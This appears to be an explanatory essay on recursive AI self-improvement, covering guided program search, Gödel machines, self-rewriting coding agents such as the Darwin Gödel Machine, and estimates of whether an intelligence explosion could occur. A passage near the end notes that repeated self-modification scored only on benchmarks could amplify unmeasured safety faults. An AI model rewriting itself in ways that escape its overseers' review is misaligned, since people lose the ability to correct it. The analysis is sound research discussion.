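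If a trained model gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰ to a 100-bit program that runs for a billion steps, the search needs about 2²⁰ × 10⁹ ≈ 10¹⁵ steps. That takes a thousandth of a second at 10¹⁸ steps a second. With a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it would take 40 trillion years. If the model needs 10¹³ operations to write one candidate program, writing a million candidates adds about 10¹⁹ operations, or ten seconds at the same speed.

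Better guidance also multiplies the length of the programs a search can find, whereas faster hardware only adds to it. Suppose there is time to try 10¹² candidates, or about 2⁴⁰. If all 73 instructions are equally likely, each takes log₂ 73 ≈ 6.2 bits, and the search can find programs of about six instructions. A model that has learned what usually comes next might need only one bit per instruction, so the search could find programs of about forty. In general, halving the bits per instruction doubles the length of the programs within reach. A thousand times more computing power adds ten bits, which is one or two instructions in the unguided case and ten in the guided one.

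The probabilities must sum to at most 1, so a model that makes some programs more likely makes others less likely. Schmidhuber describes an earlier method, adaptive Levin search, which raised the probability of each program that worked, and notes that what it learned from one problem could slow it down on the next. If the search spends half its time on the original length-based probabilities, it takes at most about twice as long as blind search, even if the model is useless. A trained model helps only if new problems resemble earlier ones, and Schmidhuber points out that the problems people set usually do.

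*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) applies the same bound to puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. A trained network gives each move a probability, and the search examines positions in increasing order of depth divided by the probability of the path that leads there. If a solution is d moves deep and its path has probability π, the search examines at most about d/π positions. For a solution 20 moves deep, with four equally likely moves at each step, the bound is about 2 × 10¹³ positions. If the network gives the right move a probability of 70% each time, the bound falls to about 25,000, and at 90% it falls to about 160. On Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the method solved most levels and examined far fewer positions than a leading planning program.

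*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) describes how researchers train the network to make this bound as small as possible. The search solves some puzzles, the solutions train the network, and the better network lets the search solve harder puzzles. This loop is a form of recursive self-improvement, though only within a class of puzzles and with a fixed test. The gain on any one puzzle is limited, because π cannot exceed 1 and the search must still examine the positions on the solution path. Raising π from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰ reduces the bound by a factor of about 10²⁴, but further training can reduce it by at most another factor of about a million. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies this kind of search to the reasoning steps that a language model proposes.

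### The ARC puzzles

Results on ARC, Chollet's set of visual puzzles, allow a comparison of unguided and guided search. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The puzzles suit program search because checking a program against the example pairs takes almost no time, and a program that reproduces them all is probably right.

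*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that most of the best early systems searched through programs, and that scores rose only gradually for several years. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations. With 100 operations, there are 10⁸ sequences of four and 10¹⁶ of eight, so this kind of search runs out of computing power on any puzzle that needs a long program.

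By 2026, systems built on trained models had nearly solved the first version of the test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a system combining several models scored 94.5% at $11.40 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 reached the 97.5% mentioned earlier. Chollet and his colleagues designed the second version, ARC-AGI-2, partly to resist brute-force search, but the same combined system scored 72.9% on it at $38.90 per puzzle.

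Many of these systems still search, but they need far fewer guesses because the model's guesses are good. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the refinement loop as the central theme of that year's progress. The loop repeatedly uses a feedback signal to make a program or model slightly better.

The comparison has weaknesses. The 2020 systems used operations that their designers had chosen to suit the puzzles, which amounts to a handmade prior, so their search was not blind in Levin's sense. The later systems were trained with vastly more computing power, and one leading entry in 2025 trained on 103,000 artificial puzzles of the same kind. Some models also produce the answer grid directly, without writing a program. Still, a thousand times more computing power would have extended the 2020 search by only one or two operations, so hardware alone cannot explain a rise from 20% to more than 90%.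 Most of the rise probably comes from what the models learned, much of it from human data.

### Wang's model of recursive search

In the ARC systems, people designed most of the training that improved the guidance. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, studied a searcher that replaces itself. Each program in a finite set proposes others with fixed probabilities. Whenever the current program proposes one with a better score, the new program takes over and makes the next proposal. The score measures how many steps a program needs, on average, to reach the best program in the set, so it rewards only skill at finding improvements.

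In his small example there are four programs, and program 1 is the best. Program 3 proposes all four with equal probability, and program 2 proposes program 1 three-quarters of the time. If program 3 keeps control throughout, it takes four proposals on average to reach program 1. If it hands control to program 2 when it proposes it, the average falls to about 2.67. Half of program 3's proposals are program 1 or program 2, so it takes two proposals on average to reach one of them. In half of those cases it has reached program 2, which needs another 4/3 proposals on average, and this adds 2/3 to the overall average.

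The advantage grows with the size of the set. Wang simulated sets of up to 2²⁰ programs, about a million, in which each program except the first could propose only 10 to 100 others, chosen at random. The number of steps needed to reach the best program grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. A searcher that kept proposing at random would need about a million steps for the largest set.

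Wang's result is about as good as any system of this kind could achieve. The system learns only whether each proposal scores better than the current program, a yes-or-no answer that gives at most one bit. Picking out one program in a million takes about 20 bits, so if the best program could be any of them, no method that gets one such answer per step can average fewer than about 19 steps.

But the score supplies those bits, and somebody has to calculate it first. Wang did so by working backwards from the best program, which requires already knowing the answer, and he notes that this takes longer than trying every program. His model therefore shows that recursion can speed up a search enormously given a reliable measure of how good each program is at finding improvements, but it doesn't show that such a measure can be obtained with a reasonable amount of computation. He suggests that a practical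 version could give each program a design task and score it on the result. This is roughly how one would assess a human engineer, and the score would be noisy and perhaps biased. Wang leaves open how much of the speed-up would remain.

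## Gödel machines and their successors that test instead of prove

Wang's recursive searcher scored each program on how well it found improvements, and he could calculate that score only because he already knew the best program. The Gödel machine needs no such score because it adopts a rewrite only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Nobody has built one that works on realistic problems, but since 2025 several research groups have built systems that rewrite their own code and test the changes instead of proving them worthwhile.

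### The parts of the machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) describes a computer that runs for T steps and divides its time between two programs. The *problem solver* deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even AIXItl. The *proof searcher* looks for rewrites that the machine can prove useful. Both programs are stored in memory that the machine can read and overwrite.

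The machine also has a list of axioms, statements that its proofs may use without proving them. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. Reward axioms give the cost of each instruction and the value of each reward. Environment axioms state what the designers assume about the world, which can be as little as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one. Other axioms cover arithmetic, probability, the initial contents of the memory (including the text of the machine's own software) and the *utility function*, the quantity that the machine has to maximise. Typically this is the expected reward from the present step t to the end of its life:

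u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher runs programs called proof techniques, which write proofs line by line. A line can be an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines, or a fact the machine has just read from its own memory. The machine can therefore run a program and use the output as a theorem. Proof techniques cannot write an invalid line, so a finished proof needs no further checking.

Alongside the proof, the technique writes a candidate program that would carry out the rewrite. The search succeeds when the proof ends in the *target theorem*:

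u(run the candidate at time t₁) > u(carry on unchanged at time t₁)

The theorem specifies a time, t₁, because the memory keeps changing while the machine reasons about it. If t₁ is still far enough in the future, the machine commits to the switch, waits until t₁ has passed and transfers control to the candidate. The candidate can overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

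### One small rewrite

Suppose a machine earns one point for every invoice it processes, never runs out of invoices and has 10¹⁵ steps left. Not counting the searcher's time, each invoice takes 1,000 steps, including 200 for a subroutine that sorts the items. A proof technique writes a candidate that replaces this subroutine with one that takes 100 steps. Making the replacement takes 5,000 steps.

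The proof starts from the text of both subroutines and uses the hardware axioms to show that they give the same output on every invoice, with the new one always 100 steps faster. It then calculates that the switch takes as long as processing five invoices and that the machine makes up this time after 50 invoices. Over its remaining life the machine processes about 1.11 trillion invoices instead of one trillion, which means a higher utility under the reward axioms.

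The proof only has to show that switching is better, not calculate the exact utility. Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. This is probably easy to justify whatever the exact utility, because the switch takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

The proof must also show that switching now does not lose any better rewrite the searcher would find later, since "carry on unchanged" includes those rewrites. Here the candidate leaves the searcher in place, so the search can continue. A candidate that deleted the searcher to save time would need a proof that nothing worth finding was left. Schmidhuber expects limited rewrites to be easier to justify than total ones for much the same reason.

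### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes this way is *globally optimal* for any formally stated utility function, provided that the axioms are consistent. By globally optimal he means that running the candidate now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one. The proof is that if some later candidate were worth waiting for, continuing the search would have the higher utility, and the target theorem would be false.

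This guarantee is weaker than its name suggests, because it compares the candidate with what this searcher would otherwise achieve, not with the best possible program. If the searcher is so slow that it will find nothing else before the machine's lifetime ends, almost any provable gain counts as globally optimal.

Consistency is also too weak a condition, because consistent axioms can be false. Schmidhuber imagines a machine with a known lifetime of 100 years that proves it should spend ten of them building faster hardware. If its axioms about the world were wrong, it could waste those ten years even though the proof was valid. The guarantee needs true axioms and a utility function that captures what the designers want. The machine can replace its utility function only if the replacement is provably better by the current function's standard, so it has no reason to correct a designer's mistake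 in it.

### Where the design breaks down

The machine has to ignore any improvement that it cannot prove is an improvement. Suppose the faster sorting subroutine had given the right output on a billion invoices, but the searcher had found no proof that it always would. The Gödel machine would not adopt it, though an engineer probably would. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments no target theorem can be proved. He thinks this should not worry anyone, since without a proof "then humans cannot do much either". But people often improve things without proofs, so this limit applies much more to the machine than to them.

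Schmidhuber has a better answer to Rice's theorem, which concerns functions with infinitely many inputs, while a machine with a limited life deals with only finitely many events. Löb's theorem is more troublesome, because the machine's future self will act on later proofs, which brings back the Löbian obstacle. He argues that a proof of the target theorem already accounts for destructive later changes. The theorem does require this, but the requirement may prevent the machine from proving that some sensible rewrites are useful.

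The time the search takes is a more immediate obstacle. The initial searcher is a version of Levin search that tries proof techniques instead of ordinary programs. If there are 50 possible instructions and all are equally likely, a technique of ten instructions has a probability of 50⁻¹⁰ and gets that fraction of the search time. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, finding a ten-instruction technique that runs for a thousand steps takes about 100 seconds, and finding a twenty-instruction one that runs for as long takes about 300 billion years.

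Levin's and Hutter's methods use fixed search procedures, whereas the Gödel machine can rewrite its own and so reduce the enormous constant factor. But the original search procedure has to find the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber's paper closes with the question of which useful theorems the designers should supply as axioms, so that the machine does not have to prove them from scratch.

The world beyond the machine is also hard to describe in axioms. Schmidhuber points out that utility is an expected value, so the machine needs only probabilities, and that machine learning researchers already prove many theorems about uncertain environments. His example is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. and shops that close at 8.30. He says it should be easy to prove that the agent must leave now, even if it has not worked out the best route. His argument is convincing if the axioms include the closing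 time.

Requiring proof that a change will help is much less convincing for modern AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool for running tests may not help a coding system, because a tool designed for one setup may confuse a model that learned to work with another. The model's billions of weights determine the result, but nobody knows a short proof of what it will be, so the obvious way to find out is to try the tool.

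A Gödel machine could in principle do the same, since it can use observations as theorems. It could run a benchmark, record the scores and derive predictions of its future performance, if an axiom linked the test tasks to the tasks it would meet later. Anyone who relies on a benchmark faces the same question of whether that link holds.

### Attempts to build one, and modern provers

Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked on implementing the Gödel machine in 2012, but their work did not lead to a practical one. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), no one found a feasible implementation until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the systems that followed no longer required proof.

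Automatic theorem proving has improved a great deal since 2012. Many AI systems that write mathematics now use Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof used it in 2024 to solve three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model trained on existing proofs can give the next step of a new proof a much higher probability than blind search would, which shortens the search in the same way as guided Levin search. Moser and colleagues also published Lean versions of their three main theorems on self-improvement.

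This probably makes proof practical for rewrites with an exact specification. For example, a present-day prover might well supply the missing proof that the sorting subroutine always works. But better provers still need someone to supply the axioms. The claim "This new prompt will make the agent fix more bugs" is about a language model and the bugs that people will report next year, and neither has an accepted formal description. None of the self-improving systems described below uses a prover to decide which rewrites to keep.

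### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues wanted to keep the self-rewriting program and drop the proof requirement. Their system works on a *coding agent*, a language model together with a *scaffold*, the ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working procedure. The agent can rewrite any part of its scaffold, but the model stays the same.

The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive of all working versions so far, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts fifty more, and the most promising versions face a larger set.

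A version can stay in the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later version might build on it. In the main run, two ancestors of the best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have ended that lineage.

After 80 iterations, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs and requests from Python projects. The run took about two weeks, and the researchers describe the cost of access to the model as significant. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the rate rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but the same agent improved only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Picking the best of many noisy scores on a small set would produce a gap like this, though with only 50 tasks, chance alone could also explain it.

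Most of the new features were sensible engineering. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers instead of all at once, and to replace a single passage instead of the entire file. It also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in coding ability did not feed back into the process. Progress began well and then tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both controls had lower final scores than the full system on both benchmarks.

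The comparison with the fixed-modifier control is evidence that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements, which distinguishes recursive self-improvement from ordinary optimisation.

The new scaffolds also worked with models and benchmarks other than those used to select them. The version developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, from 19% to 59.5%. It also raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%. The version developed on Polyglot transferred less well, raising the SWE-bench score from 20% to 24.5%.

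### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent which solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score in finished runs with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was weak, at 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot.

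The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family, or *clade*. Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its two children passed 3 of 10 each. Agent B passed only 4 of 10, but its children passed 6 and 7. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favour A as a parent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up each family's results, giving 12 out of 30 for A and 17 out of 30 for B, and so favours B. It still chooses partly at random, especially among families with few results, so that it does not abandon a promising family too early.

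This family score had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the success of later descendants, after the researchers removed the results that would have made the comparison circular. These correlations are weighted toward agents with more tests. Without the weighting, the score's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, at 0.51 against 0.41.

The system also separates creating agents from testing them, so it can stop testing a new version after a few failures and use the remaining tests on better ones. With 800 tests on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks, it took 517 hours of processor time, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

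The Huxley-Gödel Machine's final score was only slightly higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, at 56.7% (34 tasks) against 53.3% (32 tasks). The gap on Polyglot was also about two tasks. So the evidence that the Huxley-Gödel Machine saves computation is much stronger than the evidence that it finds better agents.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same decisions as the original Gödel machine if it knew the true value of each agent's clade, meaning the expected score of the best descendant the agent would have by the end of the run. The theorem assumes that proofs use no resources, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, that only the final agent's score matters and that every modification uses the same amount of resources. These assumptions remove the long proof search and the single, unrepeatable run that make the original design difficult. Wang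 and colleagues' system also has only an estimate of each clade's value, so the theorem gives little indication of how close the system comes to a Gödel machine in practice.

### Successors in 2026

In the earlier systems, an agent usually modifies itself based on a record of one failure. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives it records of one agent on two tasks, or of two different agents on the same task.

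They explain the advantage with a model in which each task needs several capabilities. Suppose an agent has one defect and fails a task that needs capabilities A, B, C, D and E. A repair to one of these five, chosen at random, has a one-in-five chance of targeting the defect. If the agent also fails a task that needs D, E, F, G and H, the defect must be in D or E, and the chance rises to one in two. Real scaffolds do not divide so neatly, and the researchers present this only as a simplified model.

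With an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, and only 200 tests, the system raised the score on SWE-bench from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

| System | Model taking the test | Benchmark | Search | Before | After | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified, subset | 80 iterations | 20.0% | 50.0% | about 2 weeks |
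| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot, full | 80 iterations | 14.2% | 30.7% | not given |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 800 tests | 40.0% | 56.7% | 517 processor-hours |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | 8,000 tests | 53.2% | 61.4% | not given |
| Huxley | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Polyglot, subset | 800 tests | 20.3% | 30.5% | 347 processor-hours |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 200 tests | 68.3% | 78.3% | 96 hours on 8 GPUs |
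| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B | Polyglot, subset | 200 tests | 50.8% | 93.2% | 40 hours on 8 GPUs |

Liu and colleagues removed each kind of comparison in turn to measure its contribution. The Polyglot score was 79.7% without comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without comparisons between agents. The second score is slightly below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. This suggests that results can vary by several points from run to run, and the researchers say that cost limited how many runs they could make. Such variation can't explain the 42-point gain on Polyglot, but it could explain the 5-point lead on SWE-bench, which amounts to three tasks.

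All three systems leave part of the improvement procedure fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that turns test results into instructions for the next modification, and the agent cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this step editable and extends the approach beyond programming. An agent that is good at a task other than programming may not be good at editing code, so its builders cannot rely on one score to measure both abilities.

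Other designs differ in when and how the rewriting happens. Gödel Agent, from 2024, modifies its own code while it is running. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), builds new tools for itself while it works on a problem. The Self-Improving Coding Agent is closer to the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) credits it as the first to use a single agent both to do the tasks and to edit all of its own code. That agent got stuck in repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 tests in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, because its inputs had grown too long for the model.

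### What testing gives up

A proof covers every case its axioms describe, but a test covers only the cases that were run, so a system that relies on tests loses the guarantee that it accepts only good changes. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that self-improving systems use by reliability, with formal verifiers highest and a system's assessment of its own work lowest. A benchmark of programming tasks is fairly reliable because the computer runs the code and checks the result, but a bad change can still pass.

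Overfitting is a greater risk when a system tries many versions on few tasks. By the earlier formula for keeping the best of several versions, the winner of 80 versions tested on 60 tasks could score up to 25 percentage points above its true success rate, at 95% confidence. An error that large would account for most of the 30-point gain reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The typical error is smaller, but the formula understates the risk here because the system built each version using the results of earlier ones.

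Tests on new tasks are therefore better evidence. The Huxley-Gödel Machine gained 8.2 points on the full SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 points, from 34.8% to 40.1%, on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that it had not used for selection, so most of the improvement seems to be real. The same agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent, a system designed by people, when both used the same model. This supports the claim that it matches human designers, but not that it surpasses them.

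Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Liu and colleagues took the scaffold that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had developed on Polyglot, where it had gained 27 points, and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, which is harder. It scored 13.3%, compared with 16.7% for the initial agent, a difference of a handful of tasks at most. The Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold did transfer, scoring 26.7%.

Even new tasks do not help if they were in the underlying model's training data. Wang and colleagues mention this concern about SWE-bench, so they also tested their agent on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent tasks. The agent solved 27.0% of them, against 24.7% for the previous leader, although the two may not have used the same model.

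A benchmark also measures only what its designers thought to include. Zhang and colleagues warn that if it leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify faults that don't affect the scores. They found no sign of harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments with strict time limits. Liu and colleagues point out that a bad edit can persist in all of an agent's descendants, though the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive lets people trace such an edit to its source and go back to an earlier version.

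### What stays fixed

None of these three systems changes the language model it runs on, and that model affects the starting score on SWE-bench. Before any self-improvement, a simple agent solved 20% of the tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025, and much the same agent solved 40% of a similar set with GPT-5 mini. The starting agent of Liu and colleagues solved 68.3% with Qwen3.6. Newer models therefore raised the starting score by about 48 points, more than any self-improvement run gained on that benchmark.

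Rewriting the scaffold alone still raised the Polyglot score by about 42 points, and the same scaffold scored 96.9% on the full benchmark with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But there is a limit to how much a scaffold can improve a given model's performance, and nobody knows where it is. Zhang and colleagues hope that future versions will rewrite their own training code to produce new models. They left this out because training a model takes far more computation than editing a scaffold.

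The test is fixed too. Once an agent solves 97% of Polyglot, its score can barely rise even if its programming improves a lot, so the system can no longer distinguish good changes from useless ones. Somebody then has to provide a harder benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but the system would then need a way to check whether the new tasks still measured what people wanted.

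## How far present self-improvement is from the limits

Every benchmark has a maximum score. Mathematicians also know the limit for a few practical tasks, and some existing programs are very close to it. Nobody knows the limit for training and running AI systems. The available evidence mostly covers how fast these systems have been improving and how much research each improvement takes.

### Known ceilings and AlphaEvolve

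A sorting method that compares two items at a time must be able to tell apart every possible order of the list, so sorting a million items takes at least 18.49 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 18.95 million. No future AI could reduce merge sort's worst case by more than about 2.4% using such comparisons, though it could still write code that makes better use of the hardware.

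Matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in training a neural network, may have more room for improvement. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, and Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 49. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers, and mathematicians soon found one with 48 that avoids complex numbers. Any method of Strassen's kind needs at least 34. The minimum is between 34 and 48, so further research might save up to 29% of the multiplications or none.

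That record has done little to make AI cheaper, because such methods need extra additions and memory traffic that often cancel the gain. AlphaEvolve's practical gain came from a better way to divide large multiplications into pieces that suit Google's chips. This made one routine 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a figure also cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose programs, so this is a case of a system speeding up the production of its own successor.

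The gain is also small. A routine that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of its own time, so if total training time fell by only about 1%, the routine must have taken up about 5% of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have left 95% of the training time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect such "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until the other parts make up most of the cost. They think this will happen mostly where results are easy to check, as with code that makes a model run faster, and less often in the design of new kinds of network.

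A 1% saving is also small compared with ordinary progress. If the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds every year, a common estimate, researchers save another 1% about every three days.

### How fast AI has become cheaper

The training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates for newer models vary much more. Tadepalli (2026) collects several in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and Cunningham and colleagues list others.

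| What researchers measured | Times cheaper each year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| All the steps of building a model, 2026 estimate | 10 | 2.7 |
| All the steps of building a model, 2025 estimate | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Training language models to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Training image classifiers to a fixed level | 2.5 | 1.1 |
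| Language-model gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The single estimates are also uncertain. The 3.2 for science questions has a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

The figure in the bottom row comes from experiments in which researchers retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The experiments accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over eleven years, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. This matters for a laboratory that hopes to keep improving its models with the chips it already has. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 on the same chips leaves capability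 at 100, but then doubling the chips raises it to 400.

They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found methods that need large scale because chips were becoming plentiful, and they might find other methods if the supply stopped growing. Nobody has tested this, because the supply is still growing.

### How much room is left

These rates don't show how much further efficiency can rise, but a comparison with people gives a very rough idea. A common guess is that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years, while the largest training runs use more than 10²⁶. A machine that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need about a hundredth of the computing power, though the uncertainty about the brain means the saving could be anywhere from nothing to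 a factor of 10,000. If efficiency triples each year, a factor of 100 is about four years of progress.

The comparison could mislead in either direction. A language model learns far more facts than any person does, and evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years before any individual began to learn. On the other hand, there is no reason to think the brain is the best possible learner.

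Today's hardware is far from its physical limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses this minimum to calculate an upper limit on how much computing a data centre can do. Today's AI chips do a few trillion simple operations per joule. Even if each operation had to erase a thousand bits, the physical minimum would allow about 100,000 times as many per joule.

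### Whether each gain pays for the next

Suppose AI systems did all the research at a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. If they halved the computing power each of them needed, the laboratory could run twice as many. Progress would accelerate if this doubled workforce found the next halving in less time than the old workforce took to find the last one.

Past research gives some idea of whether it would. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If efficiency had grown at the same rate, each doubling of research effort would have produced one doubling of efficiency, and r would be 1. This is the same r as in the growth equation if ability is measured by the amount of research needed to reach it. The last column of the table compares each rate with staff growth in this way. The results run from 0.1 to 2.7, on both sides of the threshold.

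Estimates from other fields do too. Tadepalli lists estimates of 0.83 for chess programs and 1.89 for language models. In 2025, Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated r at 1.2 from computer vision, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Each time the total amount of research doubled, the growth rate would fall by a third if r were 0.4, rise by 15% if it were 1.2 and rise sixfold if it were 3.6.

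The room left in software matters more when r is high. Suppose efficiency can rise by another factor of 100. By the time software approached its ceiling, growth would be only about twice as fast as at the start with r = 1.2, but about 28 times as fast with r = 3.6. These figures ignore the slowdown near the ceiling and the effort wasted when many researchers try the same thing. Whether an explosion could happen before a ceiling stopped it depends on r and the room left, and nobody knows either to within a factor of three.

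Tadepalli's own model also requires the share of tasks that AI can do to rise quickly, because cheaper AI researchers are of limited use if tasks that still need people hold up the rest. He estimates the speed of this rise from the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.

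Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for the range of tasks, and both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are weak and come from different periods. More usefully, efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. Learning its true rate of growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

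Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. If all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, which is below the 15% threshold.

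The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only the engineers' work. If people account for a third of research spending and chips for most of the rest, a fourfold gain for the people might raise research output by only about 60%, or 3% per point. But the threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that efficiency triples each year. With the table's tenfold estimate, it would fall to about 7%. The calculation is good evidence that the feedback is not yet far above the threshold, and weaker evidence that it is below. Cunningham and colleagues also think that each point is worth more than it used to be.

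### Experiments need chips too

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they use to test their ideas. He calls these experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. How much they limit progress depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, one input can largely replace the other, and if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on experiments, and AI multiplies the thinking by 1,000 while the number of chips for experiments stays the same. Research output then rises about 266-fold if σ = 2, less than doubles if σ = 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ = 0.

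Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives σ = 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment at close to the size of a company's best model became more expensive, even relative to salaries. If what matters is how many of these experiments a company can run, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

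So the same 27 data points support both a software explosion and a complete standstill. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, progress can accelerate on fixed chips only if new ideas get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers would cause an explosion by themselves. They consider this fairly implausible.

The data cannot show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. A constant ratio of research to training spending would not bias the result, whatever its value, but nobody has shown that the ratio was constant.

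Experiments also take time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) studies the generation time, which is the length of one trip around the feedback loop. Growth can become infinite at a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each generation adds one unit of ability and takes half as long as the one before, starting from six months, ability passes every finite level within a year. If every generation takes three months, ability stays finite at every date, however large the gains become.

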